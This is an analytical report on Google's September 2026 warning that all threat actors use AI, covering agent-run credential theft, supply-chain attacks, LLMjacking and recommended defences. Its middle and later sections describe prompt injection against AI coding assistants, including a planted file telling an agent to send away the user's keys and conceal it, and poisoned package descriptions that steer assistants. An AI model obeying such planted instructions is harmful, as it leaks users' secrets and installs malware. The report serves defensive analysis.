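# Google's September 2026 warning that all threat actors use AI, and how defenders responded

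## What Google said in September 2026

Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) tracks people who attack computer systems. On 8 September 2026 it published an edition of its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), a report on how attackers use artificial intelligence. John Hultquist, GTIG's chief analyst, commented the same day that "we can assume that all threat actors are using AI in some capacity" and that "their operations have benefited". A threat actor is a person or group that carries out or prepares hostile activity against computer systems, including criminals and hackers who work for governments.

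The comment (Google's assumption, for short) matters because companies, hospitals and public bodies plan their security around the attackers they expect to face. An attacker with AI may work faster, or against more targets at once, than one without it. Readers of the warning disagree about how many attackers use AI, and about whether it makes attacks fast enough that defenders have to work differently. Both disagreements depend a good deal on what Hultquist's sentence means.

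### Where the sentence appeared

The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) published the sentence on 8 September, as part of "a statement shared with The Hacker News". Lojo (2026) repeated that attribution two days later in *Google Warns AI Agent Attacks Put MSPs, Cloud Customers at Risk*. The statement was probably not exclusive to The Hacker News, although the attribution can give that impression. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* has the same statement word for word and does not credit The Hacker News. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) paraphrased the sentence on the day of release as a "working assumption". It also included a remark from Hultquist about criminals who target companies' AI systems, which the other outlets lack.

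All of these outlets attribute the words to Hultquist, and none presents them as a passage from the report. The sentence looks like an analyst's comment to journalists, which affects how much weight to give it. It covers all attackers, while the findings that the press took from the report concern particular groups and intrusions.

Hultquist also said that GTIG shares the general worry about vulnerabilities (software flaws that let an attacker in), but that attackers apply AI to several other areas. He said the problem will get harder as they use it "agentically". An AI agent is a language model that is given a goal and tools, then chooses and carries out several steps with little human input. He expected criminals to "gravitate to attacks that are faster than we can respond to", and cited one that took six hours.

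### The series behind the comment

Part of GTIG's evidence comes from Mandiant, the Google business that organisations call in to investigate break-ins. In its May 2026 edition, GTIG also named Gemini (Google's AI model) and GTIG's own research as sources. CyberInsider gives a similar list for September: Mandiant's investigations, Google's tracking of threat actors, and activity that Google's platform defences detected. Mandiant sees what an intruder did inside a victim's network, while misuse of Gemini reveals what an attacker asked for but much less about what the attacker did with the answer.

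The AI Threat Tracker grew out of an analysis of January 2025, in which GTIG had found attackers using Gemini to work faster and gaining no new abilities from it. The later editions each added something:

- 5 November 2025: Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) added malware (hostile software) that calls a language model while it runs. APT28, a group with Russian government backing, used one such program against Ukraine, and a language model wrote the commands with which it gathered documents.
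- 12 February 2026: Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) added a focus on distillation attacks, in which someone sends a model large numbers of questions and trains another model on the answers. One campaign against Gemini ran to more than 100,000 prompts.
- 11 May 2026: Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) added the first zero-day exploit that GTIG believes an attacker developed with AI. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw, and a zero-day is a flaw for which the software's maker has no fix yet, usually because the maker does not know of it.
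- 8 September 2026: the edition that prompted Hultquist's comment added a criminal campaign in which agents did most of the work. It also covered what Lojo calls LLMjacking, the use of stolen accounts or cloud resources to run AI models at the victim's expense.

In November 2025, GTIG forecast that AI use would become increasingly common among threat actors. In February 2026, it still had not seen state-backed groups achieve "breakthrough capabilities". By May, it described the "industrial-scale application of generative models" by attackers. Hultquist began his September sentence with "At this point", which suggests that he thought the November forecast had come true.

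The September edition also followed a criminal group that GTIG calls both TeamPCP and UNC6780. An UNC number is Google's label for a cluster of activity that it has not yet tied to one of its named groups. TeamPCP specialises in supply-chain attacks, which reach victims through software or services they already trust. Here it used PyPI, npm and Docker Hub, public collections from which programmers download ready-made components. Hultquist told SiliconANGLE that such groups are a newer category because they target AI systems as companies install them. His sentence about "all threat actors" concerns attackers who use AI, and a group can attack AI systems without using AI itself.

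### Prompting, automation and agents

Google presented the September findings as part of a longer progression. eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns Hackers Are Turning AI Agents Into Attack Tools* (2026) describes attackers moving from simple prompting to AI-assisted automation and then to agent-run operations. People do less of the work at each stage.

In prompting, a person types a request, reads the answer and decides what to do with it. Google reported in February that APT41, a group based in China, used Gemini this way, giving it the instruction pages of publicly available tools and asking for explanations and examples.

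In AI-assisted automation, people set the sequence of steps, but software sends the prompts and collects the answers, so nobody has to read each answer before the work continues. A case from May fits this description, although Google did not label it that way. The North Korean group APT45 sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known vulnerabilities and check whether exploit code for them worked. GTIG judged that an exploit arsenal of that size would be impractical to manage without AI.

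In agent-run operations, attackers also let the AI choose the steps. In May GTIG described a suspected Chinese group that had used two agent tools, Hexstrike and Strix, against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. Hexstrike kept a record of the systems it had found and switched between scanning programs based on that record. Strix looked for vulnerabilities and tested whether they were real. The September example was a credential harvesting campaign, which collected passwords, keys and access tokens in bulk and took under six hours.

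GTIG had not observed fully autonomous attack pipelines used against real targets, according to SiliconANGLE, and even in the six-hour campaign the attacker gave the agents a prompt and written instructions. SecurityBrief Asia likewise reported that the research describes an incremental shift, not a sudden jump to full autonomy.

That limit held for about ten weeks. On 16 November 2026 GTIG published the next edition, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), subtitled "Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold", and announced it in Google's *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026). *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reported that one framework had exploited flaws without human input. The flaws already had patches, so the victims at risk were those who had not installed them. Exploiting a flaw is only one part of an intrusion, so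 this does not show that a whole attack ran without human involvement. Still, the September edition is now out of date as a source for the view that people remain in charge of every attack.

### How much the sentence commits Google to

Assuming that every attacker uses AI can be good planning advice even if some attackers do not. A hospital seldom knows in advance who will attack it, so it has to choose what kind of attacker to prepare for. If it prepares for one with AI and meets one without, it probably loses little, because much of the preparation helps in either case. Two examples are least privilege, which means giving each person, program or agent only the access its task needs, and containment, which means stopping an intrusion from spreading by steps such as revoking credentials or isolating a system.

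"All" is a much stronger word. Taken as a statement of fact, Google's assumption is false if even one group does not use AI. The category of threat actors also has no clear boundary, since it includes intelligence services, ransomware gangs, and individuals who buy ready-made tools. Even GTIG, with its broad visibility, uses UNC numbers to track clusters of activity that it cannot yet attribute to anyone.

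Google's claim that all threat actors use AI is defensible because it includes the words "in some capacity", which set the bar very low. Google reported in February that APT42, a group backed by the Iranian government, used Gemini to translate into and out of local languages. The phrase covers an attacker who writes a phishing email (a message that tricks the reader into giving up a password or opening a hostile file), has a chatbot turn it into good English, and sends it to one person. The chatbot does a few seconds of work, while the attacker chooses the victim, thinks up the pretext, and has to use any password that comes back. The phrase also covers an attacker who gives an agent a goal and a page of instructions, then leaves it to scan thousands of machines, repair its own code when something fails, and collect passwords.

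The two cases call for different responses. Defenders can no longer rely on clumsy grammar to spot the email, while the agent may take away most of the time they have to react. Hultquist's first sentence covers both cases equally, but by GTIG's own evidence, most attackers' use of AI is closer to the email. Google wrote in May that attackers most commonly use language models as everyone else does, for research and troubleshooting. If that counts as using AI, it is quite plausible that nearly every attacker does, but defenders would then learn rather little from this about what to expect.

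The fact that threat actors use AI does not mean their operations have benefited from it. Google's reports include some attempts that failed or backfired. In November 2025 Google described an Iranian state group, TEMP.Zagros, that asked Gemini for help with a script and in the process revealed the address of its control server and an encryption key. Google used the information to disrupt the group's campaign. In February 2026 GTIG reported that the Chinese group UNC795 had used Gemini several days a week, and that the model had not complied with the group's attempts to create capabilities that break Google's rules. In September an alleged Chinese espionage group tried to have Gemini design an automated framework for testing a network's defences. According to SiliconANGLE, the group never got past the attempt, and Google disabled the accounts and other assets behind it.

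In a larger number of cases than these, AI saved attackers time, though often only modestly. Mitchell (2026), in *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops*, reports that state-backed influence operators became more productive at translating, creating content and inventing false personas, without a major improvement in what their campaigns achieved. Hultquist did not say how much attackers benefit. The published cases show at most that AI speeds up many attackers' routine work and has helped a few of them much more than that.

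### The British assessment of 2024

The UK government's National Cyber Security Centre, which advises British organisations on computer security, had made a similar assessment in January 2024. In *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, it judged that every type of threat actor, from states to unskilled criminals, was "already using AI, to varying degrees".

The British phrase "to varying degrees", like Hultquist's "in some capacity", lets trivial use count. But the British claim is narrower. "All types" of threat actor use AI if some spies, some skilled criminals and some unskilled ones do, and an analyst can establish that with a handful of good examples from each category. Hultquist's "all threat actors" includes every member of every category, which no number of examples can establish. However, the British analysts stated their claim as a fact about the present, while Hultquist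 only said what one can assume.

They also differ on who benefits and when. The Centre's judgement was largely a forecast that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of attacks over the following two years, but unevenly, with the clearest help coming in reconnaissance and in deceiving people. It expected the more sophisticated uses to be limited to actors with good training data, expertise and money, and thought advanced uses were unlikely before 2025. Hultquist said that all threat actors had already benefited.

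Google had new evidence about agents in 2026, though its assumption was no broader than before. In February GTIG had found one tool, AutoGPT, whose advertising promised autonomous agents, but Google had no evidence that anyone had used such capabilities in a real attack. In May it had evidence of the suspected Chinese group using Hexstrike and Strix. By September it had evidence of a criminal using a coding chatbot and a set of instruction files who, as ITPro put it, could operate at a scale and speed usually associated with larger and better-resourced groups. This case counts against the British forecast that only well-funded actors would make sophisticated use of AI.

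## The incidents behind Google's warning

Hultquist gave no argument for his claim that all threat actors use AI, but the incidents in Google's September report suggest one. They involve both criminals and state-backed spies, and anyone can buy or download most of the AI tools involved. If a criminal with no known backing can run a large operation with a coding chatbot, a company has little reason to expect that its own attacker won't use one. Some incidents support this argument much better than others, and the campaign that took six hours supports it best.

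### The six-hour campaign

Mandiant investigators traced the campaign to a suspected financially motivated actor who first broke into an organisation's cloud infrastructure (the computers and storage it uses over the internet), SiliconANGLE reported. In ITPro's article, the attacker also breaks in before deploying AI agents, although the opening sentence gives the impression that the agents did the break-in too. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* is the most precise about timing. The six hours began once the attacker had compromised the cloud infrastructure, so the figure excludes the time taken to break in.

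Once inside, the attacker built a group of agents from a prompt, a set of playbooks (written step-by-step procedures) and an AI chatbot that writes code on request. ITPro describes the playbooks as "preconfigured", so the attacker probably had at least some of them ready beforehand. This is another reason to think the whole job took longer than six hours. The next campaign could also start from the same playbooks.

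The agents then ran the operation with little human input. They scanned for weaknesses, fixed errors as they came up, and kept changing the IP addresses (the numbers that identify machines on the internet) their traffic came from.

The repair work is probably the most important of these for defenders. Attackers have long automated their work with scripts (fixed lists of commands), as GTIG acknowledged in a passage in Gizmodo's *Silicon Valley's AI Agent Push Has Been Paying Off*. But a script tends to stop at an error its author did not foresee, and someone then has to notice, find the cause and fix it. Morris points out in *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow* that cyber defence depends partly on the time attackers spend moving between tasks. Attackers lose less of that time when their agents repair their own tools.

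By the end, the attacker had thousands of credentials belonging to people and organisations other than the owner of the breached cloud account. The attacker used the owner's machines, so the traffic came from addresses with a good reputation and looked legitimate. Defenders elsewhere who block addresses with a bad record would have had no reason to block these.

According to CyberInsider, GTIG's researchers thought the campaign was significant for its speed and independence, but saw no new hacking technique in it. The speed is hard to judge because the press coverage doesn't say how long a competent human team would have needed. No outlet reported how many of the credentials still worked or what the attacker did with them. The case is still fairly strong evidence that a criminal ran a large theft with AI agents doing most of the work, which is a much bigger role for AI than polishing a phishing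 email.

SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* attributes the six-hour campaign to UNC6780, the supply-chain group also known as TeamPCP. This is probably a mistake, because Infosecurity Magazine covers UNC6780 at length but treats the campaign separately, and describes the campaign's attacker only as financially motivated. SiliconANGLE does much the same. If SecurityWeek were right, two of Google's main examples would come from a single group, and the evidence would cover fewer attackers than it seems to.

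### The Recon server

GTIG separately discovered an exposed command-and-control server, a machine that an attacker uses to direct hostile software. It held a system called Recon for scouting targets and managing stolen credentials. File names listed by CyberInsider suggest that the server held written instructions and stored memory for AI agents. Infosecurity Magazine reported that shortly after GTIG identified the server, the exposed directory became a working dashboard that organised and checked more than 23,800 secrets in real time. These included keys to cloud and AI services.

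The checking matters because a thief with 23,800 secrets does not know which still work, and testing them by hand is slow. eSecurity Planet wrote that automated systems in general may lead to stolen data being used sooner, which leaves its owner less time to change a password before somebody tries it.

Mitchell ends with a GTIG statement that "this operation" marked a move from passive infostealers to "offensive agentic harvesting". An infostealer is a program that copies saved passwords and similar data from an infected computer. Mitchell does not make clear which operation GTIG meant, but Recon is the most likely, because Infosecurity Magazine uses the same phrase about it.

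Google did not tie Recon to the six-hour campaign, but the two are easy to confuse because both involve agents, instruction files and stolen credentials. Techzine's *Google: hackers built an attack campaign in six hours using AI* attributes to the campaign two instruction files that CyberInsider lists among the contents of the Recon server. Nothing in the reporting shows that agents can steal 23,800 secrets in six hours, though readers who confuse the cases might conclude this. No outlet reported how long Recon's owner had been collecting secrets, or how much of the collecting the agents did. If different people are behind the two cases, Recon supports Google's assumption by adding a second attacker who apparently built agents into the handling of stolen credentials.

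### UNC6780 and the software supply chain

In March 2026 UNC6780 planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a program that passes requests to different AI models. UNC6780 has since carried out large-scale compromises across the software collections PyPI, npm and Docker Hub. Mitchell says it used hijacked developer accounts, published malicious copies of genuine packages, and altered the automated workflows that turn code into finished software. Few programmers read every component they download from these collections, and one bad component can end up in the products of many companies.

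GTIG thinks AI has made this kind of attack easier in two ways, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Companies have adopted AI models quickly, so there are many more open-source components made for AI work, and each is a possible way in for attackers. AI assistants have also sped up programming, and GTIG thinks developers now probably look less closely at the outside packages they use.

The group also used AI coding assistants to attack the people using them. Its credential stealer, which Google calls DUSTMAKER, hid files in the folders where the assistants keep their settings for a project. An assistant that read those files could run the attacker's scripts. This could happen even to a careful programmer because, as Morris notes, an AI tool can encounter malicious instructions just by reading a project it was asked to analyse. ITPro adds that the group altered package descriptions so that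 AI assistants would recommend malicious packages to developers. UNC6780 also tried to stop AI-based security scanners from examining its malicious code.

Some of the group's packages passed the usual checks, which may be what worries defenders most. DUSTMAKER stole access tokens from GitHub Actions, a service that builds and publishes software automatically. Techzine reported that the group could use these tokens to publish packages with valid proof of their origin. Such proof shows that the expected system built a package, but not that the code was clean beforehand, so a company that verified the origin of every component could still have installed these packages.

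UNC6780 sells the AI credentials it collects to other criminals, so its break-ins can give many others access to AI. It has also publicly released malware, including Shai-Hulud and Miasma, according to SecurityWeek. GTIG expects that the publicity and apparent success of the group's malware "will likely spur adversary emulation". If so, more attackers should learn to exploit AI tools, but this forecast is little evidence of how many attackers use AI today.

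It is less clear that UNC6780 itself uses AI. SecurityWeek presents the group as one of many that use AI as a "force multiplier", but its example is the six-hour campaign. dev.ua's *Hackers are creating AI frameworks for mass credential theft*, which relays a report by the security news site BleepingComputer, lists UNC6780 among the users of AI without saying what the group used it for. The detailed accounts are almost entirely about AI belonging to UNC6780's victims. Hultquist's phrase "in some capacity" is arguably loose enough to cover a coding assistant that runs the group's script, though most readers would probably expect it to mean more than that.

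### AI models and research as loot

In the second quarter of 2026, Mandiant investigated several cases in which attackers copied a company's AI material and threatened to publish it unless the company paid. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the victims were in technology, healthcare, pharmaceuticals, and media and entertainment, in North America and Europe. Attackers took drug research and a proprietary AI model from one healthcare organisation, and source code, prompts, model scripts and secrets from a company that generates media with AI.

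A stolen model is harder to deal with than a stolen password, because the owner can cancel the password but can't stop the copied model from working. Backups help a company recover when criminals lock its files, but not when they threaten to publish what they stole. Companies that have spent heavily on a model have good reason to guard it as closely as their research data.

These cases are much weaker evidence for Google's assumption. Nothing in the press accounts indicates that the thieves used AI to get in, find the models or write the ransom demand. They may well have, but counting them as AI users for that reason relies on the assumption that the cases are supposed to support.

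Some attackers try to copy a model without breaking in. Google reported coordinated distillation campaigns against its models "on a regular basis", some of them with more than 100 million prompts. The campaign it described in February used more than 100,000, so the largest figure has grown roughly a thousandfold in seven months, if Google counted campaigns the same way in both reports. According to Morris, some campaigns used thousands of compromised or fraudulent accounts. The people behind them may be building a competing model and have no interest in stealing passwords. Gizmodo notes that AI developers have long used distillation to make new models, and that Google treats unauthorised distillation as a breach of its terms of service. A hospital or bank can learn very little about its own attackers from these campaigns, although the people running them certainly use AI.

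### AI run on other people's computers

UNC6508 is an espionage group linked to China that has targeted academic, medical and military research institutions in North America. Ticong (2026), in *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks*, traces its attacks to 2023. The group repeatedly targeted REDCap, a system researchers use in medical and scientific studies, and stayed in some networks for more than a year before anyone noticed. In one documented case, it got into an administrator's account and used ordinary email rules to forward selected messages to itself. GTIG described that campaign in June 2026.

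In September GTIG added that it suspected UNC6508 of running open-weight AI models inside cloud environments that the group had breached. Anybody can download an open-weight model and run it on a sufficiently powerful machine. A company that offers a model over the internet can watch for misuse and close the accounts responsible. When an attacker runs a downloaded model on a victim's machines, no AI company sees the prompts, and the victim pays for the computing. Ticong observes that detection then depends more on the victim's own security controls. Research institutions may easily overlook an extra AI workload because they already use a lot of computing power.

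SiliconANGLE and Ticong call the activity suspected, which is the safer wording, while ITPro and Techzine state it as fact. Gizmodo quotes GTIG as writing that UNC6508 "continues to research how to set up and use AI tools", which suggests the group is still learning. No outlet reported what the group did with the models once they were running. The case is decent evidence that a capable espionage group uses AI, or is trying to, but weak evidence that AI has helped its operations.

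If attackers move to models they run themselves, Google will find fewer of them in Gemini's records, and a group's absence from those records will no longer suggest that it works without AI. That is a reason to plan for attackers who use AI, but it also makes it harder to check Google's assumption that they all do.

In the April LLMjacking case, the intruder apparently wanted the computing power itself. Mandiant found that someone had entered a victim's cloud environment with an exposed GitHub access token. The intruder switched on AI services, started machines with powerful graphics processors (the chips that run most AI models), and asked the cloud provider to let the account use more of them. A victim may first notice this kind of theft on its bill. Techzine cites an estimate from Sysdig, a cloud security company, that LLMjacking can cost a victim more than $100,000 a day, although that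 figure is not about the April case.

Criminals also buy and sell access to AI. Mitchell reported that underground demand was rising for accounts with Gemini, Claude and coding tools such as Cursor Pro and Devin, and that average prices had more than doubled during 2026. Some infostealers now look for the settings files of coding assistants, which can contain keys to paid AI services.

The prices reflect the behaviour of many buyers, whereas each incident involves one attacker or a few. The price of stolen access would be expected to rise if many criminals had started using AI, but it could also rise for other reasons. AI companies may have become better at closing stolen accounts, which would reduce supply, and some buyers may just want a cheap subscription. Techzine mentions an earlier LLMjacking campaign in which the sellers undercut the retail price by 40 to 60 percent, a discount that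 would appeal to people with no interest in hacking. The April intruder may also have meant to resell the capacity. The reports mention "unauthorised AI workloads" but don't identify their purpose.

### State groups and Gemini

Google has more direct evidence about state-backed groups, because some of them type their requests into Google's own model. The September coverage includes groups linked to four governments:

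- Basin Castle, linked to China, used language models to profile important targets, draft and translate messages meant to deceive them, write malware, and solve problems after a break-in.
- Ravine Castle, also known as APT24 and also linked to China, used Gemini in every phase of its operations, from gathering intelligence to developing tools. It also had the model generate political propaganda.
- Calanque Ion is another name for APT42, the Iranian group that used Gemini for translation. SecurityWeek reports that it also looked for target email addresses with AI, and Cybersecurity Dive adds that it tried to reverse-engineer software, which means working out how a program functions without its source code.
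- Midnight Neptune, or UNC1069, is linked to North Korea and has increasingly used AI in support of cryptocurrency theft.
- UNC5792, based in Russia, experimented with AI models in bots that search channels on the messaging service Telegram for information of interest to the Russian authorities.

Most of this is the ordinary kind of use that Google described in May. It is still good evidence for the first half of Hultquist's sentence, because these groups have different sponsors and aims, and they all use AI.

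The second half of the claim, that their operations have benefited, is harder to establish from prompts. According to dev.ua, Google said that Gemini detected most abuse attempts early, which allowed the company to block the accounts involved. Google can only count the attempts it eventually noticed, so "most" may be an overstatement. If the statement is right, however, many attackers got less out of Gemini than they hoped, which is slightly at odds with the claim that all of them have gained from AI.

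Another group linked to China, with a history of targeting governments, used a tool that let it switch between Gemini, Claude and Codex (OpenAI's coding tool). It had the models write exploit scripts, draft deceptive emails and fix errors. When an attacker spreads its requests over several companies' models, each company sees only part of the operation. The group wanted an automated pipeline for breaking into systems and for the work that follows a break-in. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the group "built" this pipeline, but Mitchell and SecurityWeek describe it as experimenting with AI tools to build one, and neither reports a finished product or a victim.

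### The limits in Google's own findings

Press reports differ on what GTIG had not seen. According to SiliconANGLE, it had not seen any fully autonomous attack pipeline. CyberInsider's version is narrower and rules out only end-to-end pipelines that discover zero-days and exploit them against real targets. Morris also limits the statement to zero-days. Under the narrower version, Google left open whether agents might already be attacking on their own through flaws that the software's maker had fixed. The framework that Markovic described in November exploited flaws of that kind, so it contradicts SiliconANGLE's version but not CyberInsider's.

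Google was not entirely consistent about autonomy either. In a passage Gizmodo quotes, GTIG wrote that groups were creating systems that can make dynamic decisions "without the need for human oversight". That describes the middle of the six-hour campaign well, but not its beginning, when the attacker broke in and set the agents' goal.

A Chinese espionage group tried to design a more ambitious framework with Gemini but did not finish it. Its agents were supposed to observe a target, reason about what to do next and carry out tasks in unpredictable surroundings. A criminal with a coding chatbot assembled a working set of agents within hours, although a state-linked group would normally have more people and money. The criminal's task was probably easier. Bulk credential harvesting repeats similar steps against many systems, and it does not matter much if most attempts fail. An agent that explores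 a single well-defended network has to respond to whatever it finds there, and one clumsy step may alert the defenders. If this explanation is right, agents will help with bulk theft sooner than with careful espionage.

AI had also brought no major leap in influence operations, which try to sway public opinion under false identities. Iranian operators used AI to write detailed prompts for image generators, down to camera angles and studio lighting, so that they would produce convincing photographs of people who do not exist. Some operators also experimented with bots that would argue with real people online, but Mitchell said Google had not seen anyone deploy one successfully in a live campaign.

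### What the cases prove

Some cases support Google's assumption that all threat actors use AI, while others support a different warning, that companies' AI systems have become worth attacking. Two questions distinguish these two kinds of cases.

| Case | Did the attackers use AI? | Were AI systems or AI access a target? |
|---|---|---|
| Six-hour campaign | Yes, for most of the work after the break-in | Not reported |
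| Recon server | Very probably | Partly: the secrets included keys to AI services |
| UNC6780 | Unclear, apart from its abuse of victims' AI tools | Yes |
| Extortion cases | Not reported | Yes |
| UNC6508 | Suspected | Yes: it also sought AI research |
| April LLMjacking case | Unclear: it ran AI workloads of unknown purpose | Yes |
| State groups' use of Gemini and other models | Yes | Mostly no |

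The evidence of AI use is strongest for the six-hour campaign and the state groups, and nearly as strong for Recon. These cases involve thieves, spies and propagandists, and groups linked to four governments. They show that many kinds of threat actor use AI, and a defender would be unwise to assume that any particular kind does not.

These cases cannot show that every threat actor uses AI, because GTIG chose them for a report about AI, which would not include attackers who work without it. A better test would be to count how many of the intrusions Mandiant investigated in the same quarter were ones in which it found no sign of AI. Coverage of the report does not include that count.

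Because AI tools are cheap and available, nearly any attacker could use them, but that doesn't show that all attackers do. Most people with a tedious job and access to a chatbot will at least try it, but some attackers already have methods that work. A gang that buys stolen passwords and finds that enough of them still work has no pressing need for AI agents.

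## The defensive measures Google recommends

Most of the measures Google recommends limit what an intruder can do with a stolen access token or a poisoned software component, whether or not the intruder uses AI. Google also wants companies to protect the coding assistants and models they now have, and to use AI for defence.

The press accounts of the September report contain little advice from Google, and the recommendations at the end of Lojo's article are Lojo's own. The measures described here therefore come from Google's companion publications. The longest list is in *Batten Down Your Packages* (Vanderlee and Carrera, 2026), which GTIG and Mandiant published on 30 July for companies worried about supply-chain attacks. Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026), published in September, draws on GTIG's findings and adds controls for coding assistants.

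### Credentials that expire

An access token is a string of characters that a program presents in place of a password. Anyone who copies one can use it until it expires or its owner revokes it. Vanderlee and Carrera recommend that automated systems switch from permanent tokens to OpenID Connect, a protocol in which a system proves its identity when it starts a job and gets a token that lasts a few minutes. They suggest that the personal access tokens programmers use to reach their code last at most seven days. They also suggest hardware security keys, which a thief cannot copy over the internet.

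Expiry helps only after a theft, and how much it helps depends on how soon someone uses the stolen token. UNC6780 sells many of the credentials it steals, and a token that lasts a few minutes will probably expire before a buyer tries it. Recon's owner, who checked secrets in real time, could use many of them sooner. Short expiry doesn't stop malware that uses a token within seconds of stealing it.

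Short-lived tokens also need narrow permissions. Google's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* describes attackers who used language models to automate credential harvesting and went from one developer's machine to full administrator access in the company's cloud. In under 72 hours, they had abused the OpenID Connect trust between the company's build service and its cloud platform. Tokens of this kind usually expire quickly, but that gives little protection if each one has administrator permissions. Under least privilege, a job that publishes a website gets a token that can only publish that website.

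### Software packages and build systems

The number of identified malicious open-source packages rose by 1,444 percent, or roughly fifteenfold, from 2024 to 2025, according to Open Source Security Foundation figures that Vanderlee and Carrera cite. Some of the increase may reflect better detection.

The simplest countermeasure Vanderlee and Carrera recommend is a cooldown of at least 24 hours. Programmers' tools often install the newest version of a component as soon as it appears. A cooldown makes them ignore any version below a certain age, which gives other people time to find and report malicious code.

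This would have worked well against the March 2026 attack on axios, a component downloaded more than 100 million times a week. The North Korean group Midnight Neptune tricked its way into the maintainer's account and published versions that installed a backdoor, a program that gives an attacker remote access. The malicious versions were gone from npm within three hours, so a company with a 24-hour cooldown would not have installed them. GTIG helped affected customers in at least 13 countries.

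Cooldowns also delay genuine security fixes, so a company needs a way to let urgent ones through. They also depend on somebody examining the new version in the meantime.

Vanderlee and Carrera also advise companies to turn off install scripts for all packages except those that need them. These scripts are commands that a package runs during installation, and attackers often use them to steal credentials from programmers' machines. Malicious code elsewhere in a package can still run later, when a program uses the package.

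Some of this protection is now automatic. In July 2026, npm version 12 stopped running install scripts by default, and Dependabot, a tool that proposes software updates, began waiting three days before proposing a new version. The same month, PyPI began refusing new files for any version more than 14 days old. Careful companies often stick to one version of a component that they trust, but an attacker with a stolen token could previously add a malicious file to that old version, as Vanderlee and Carrera report from the LiteLLM attack. These changes may well prevent more attacks than the written advice, since they also protect people who never read it.

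Other measures protect the machines that turn code into finished software. In some of its attacks, UNC6780 got in through the GitHub setting "pull_request_target". When an outsider proposes a change to a project, this setting starts an automated job with access to the project's secrets. If the job runs the outsider's code, that code can read the secrets. Vanderlee and Carrera want companies to strictly limit the setting's use.

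They also recommend build machines that the company erases after a single job, so that malware cannot remain for the next one. If malware does run, a firewall that allows outgoing connections only to approved addresses can keep it from sending stolen secrets to the attacker. This helps less if the attacker can use a service that the company has to allow, such as GitHub itself.

When prevention fails, a company needs to know quickly whether it is affected. Vanderlee and Carrera therefore recommend a software bill of materials, an automatically updated list of every component in a company's programs. Without one, a company that hears about a poisoned package may spend days finding out which of its programs contain it.

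### Why a signed package can still be malicious

Vanderlee and Carrera also recommend signed provenance, a digitally signed record of which system built a package and from what source code. Google originally developed SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a common standard for such records. Google Cloud Community guidance is to aim for SLSA Level 3, which involves strict access controls and short-lived build machines.

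In a normal release, the build service gives the build job a short-lived token that identifies the project. The job sends the token to a signing service, which accepts it as proof of identity and issues what the job needs to sign the package. Customers' software can check that the signature is genuine and belongs to the expected project, and that the file has not changed since it was signed.

UNC6780's credential stealer, DUSTMAKER, takes the token before the legitimate job has finished with it. Lojo reports that it copies the token from the build machine's memory, then uses it to publish malicious packages with valid SLSA Level 3 records. A customer who checks such a package will find that the signature is genuine, the file is unchanged, and the identity is the publisher's. These checks don't show who was using the token or whether the code is harmless. Vanderlee and Carrera describe signed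 provenance as evidence that nobody has tampered with the code, but it only covers tampering after signing.

Short-lived tokens and temporary build machines give less protection here than one might expect. Malware can use a token within the few minutes before it expires, and erasing the machine after the job is too late to stop a theft during it. The publisher has to keep the malware out of the build. For the customer, the cooldown is probably better protection than checking signatures, because it works even when the attacker has all of the publisher's credentials. Signatures are still worth checking, since they can expose a package altered by an attacker without those credentials.

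### The files that coding assistants follow

Attackers such as UNC6780 steer coding assistants through the project files that the assistants read. *Beyond source code* (Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra, 2026) sorts the risks into four kinds: files that run commands, files that give the assistant instructions, settings that connect it to outside services, and extensions that add features. Quintero works at VirusTotal, Google's service for scanning suspicious files, and Kapellmann Zafra works at GTIG.

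One of their examples posed as a coding challenge. When a programmer opened the project folder, a settings file made the editor download code from the internet and run it. The technique resembled North Korean campaigns that target IT professionals with fake technical tests. Another file contained instructions for an AI agent to send away the user's keys as "maintenance" and not to mention this to the user. It had been on VirusTotal for nearly two months without being detected. Traditional scanners look for known patterns of malicious code, and this file contained only plain English.

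Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra recommend that companies decide which files of this kind a project may contain, and review any change to them before it enters the shared code. This is meant to stop a malicious file from spreading from one programmer to the rest of a team. It would catch some of DUSTMAKER's files, but only if they reach the shared code. Malware already on a programmer's machine can write to the assistant's folders directly, without review.

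They therefore also recommend least privilege for the assistants. An assistant that can read one project but not the folder where a programmer keeps passwords will do less harm if it follows a malicious instruction.

Mandiant investigated a case in which an attacker hijacked an AI coding session at a software company, and the assistant recommended a package that the attacker had poisoned. After the developer's machine installed it, the attacker stole GitHub tokens and released the Shai-Hulud worm, which copies itself, into about 100 of the company's internal code repositories. The attacker then poisoned one of the company's own packages, and another employee installed it.

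Mandiant's controls for this case correspond quite closely to its steps:

- Before installing any package that an assistant recommends, a small checking program compares it with an approved list. It also compares the file's checksum, a short code calculated from the contents, with the expected one. This would have stopped the first infection.
- Programmers' machines keep tokens and keys where extensions cannot read them, which makes the theft of the GitHub tokens harder.
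- The machines download packages only through an internal store that the company controls.

The internal store alone would not have protected the second employee, because the poisoned package came from the company itself. A checksum would have helped if the company had recorded it before the attacker changed the package. But if the company's tools automatically approve each new version, they also approve the malicious version's checksum.

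### One leaked token, step by step

The April LLMjacking case shows how several of these measures work together. An intruder used an exposed GitHub token to switch on AI services and rent graphics processors in a company's cloud. Mitchell reports that the intruder also set up tools for reaching AI models and asked for higher quotas, which are the cloud provider's caps on how much of a resource an account can use.

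The coverage does not explain how the intruder used a token for GitHub, where companies store code, to get into a cloud account. The intruder may have found cloud keys in the code, or changed an automated job that already had permission to act in the cloud.

Short token life would have applied first. Under the seven-day limit, a token that leaked in early March would have expired by April, but the limit would have made no difference if the intruder found the token within an hour. Expiry also doesn't remove any new credentials that an intruder creates while the original token still works.

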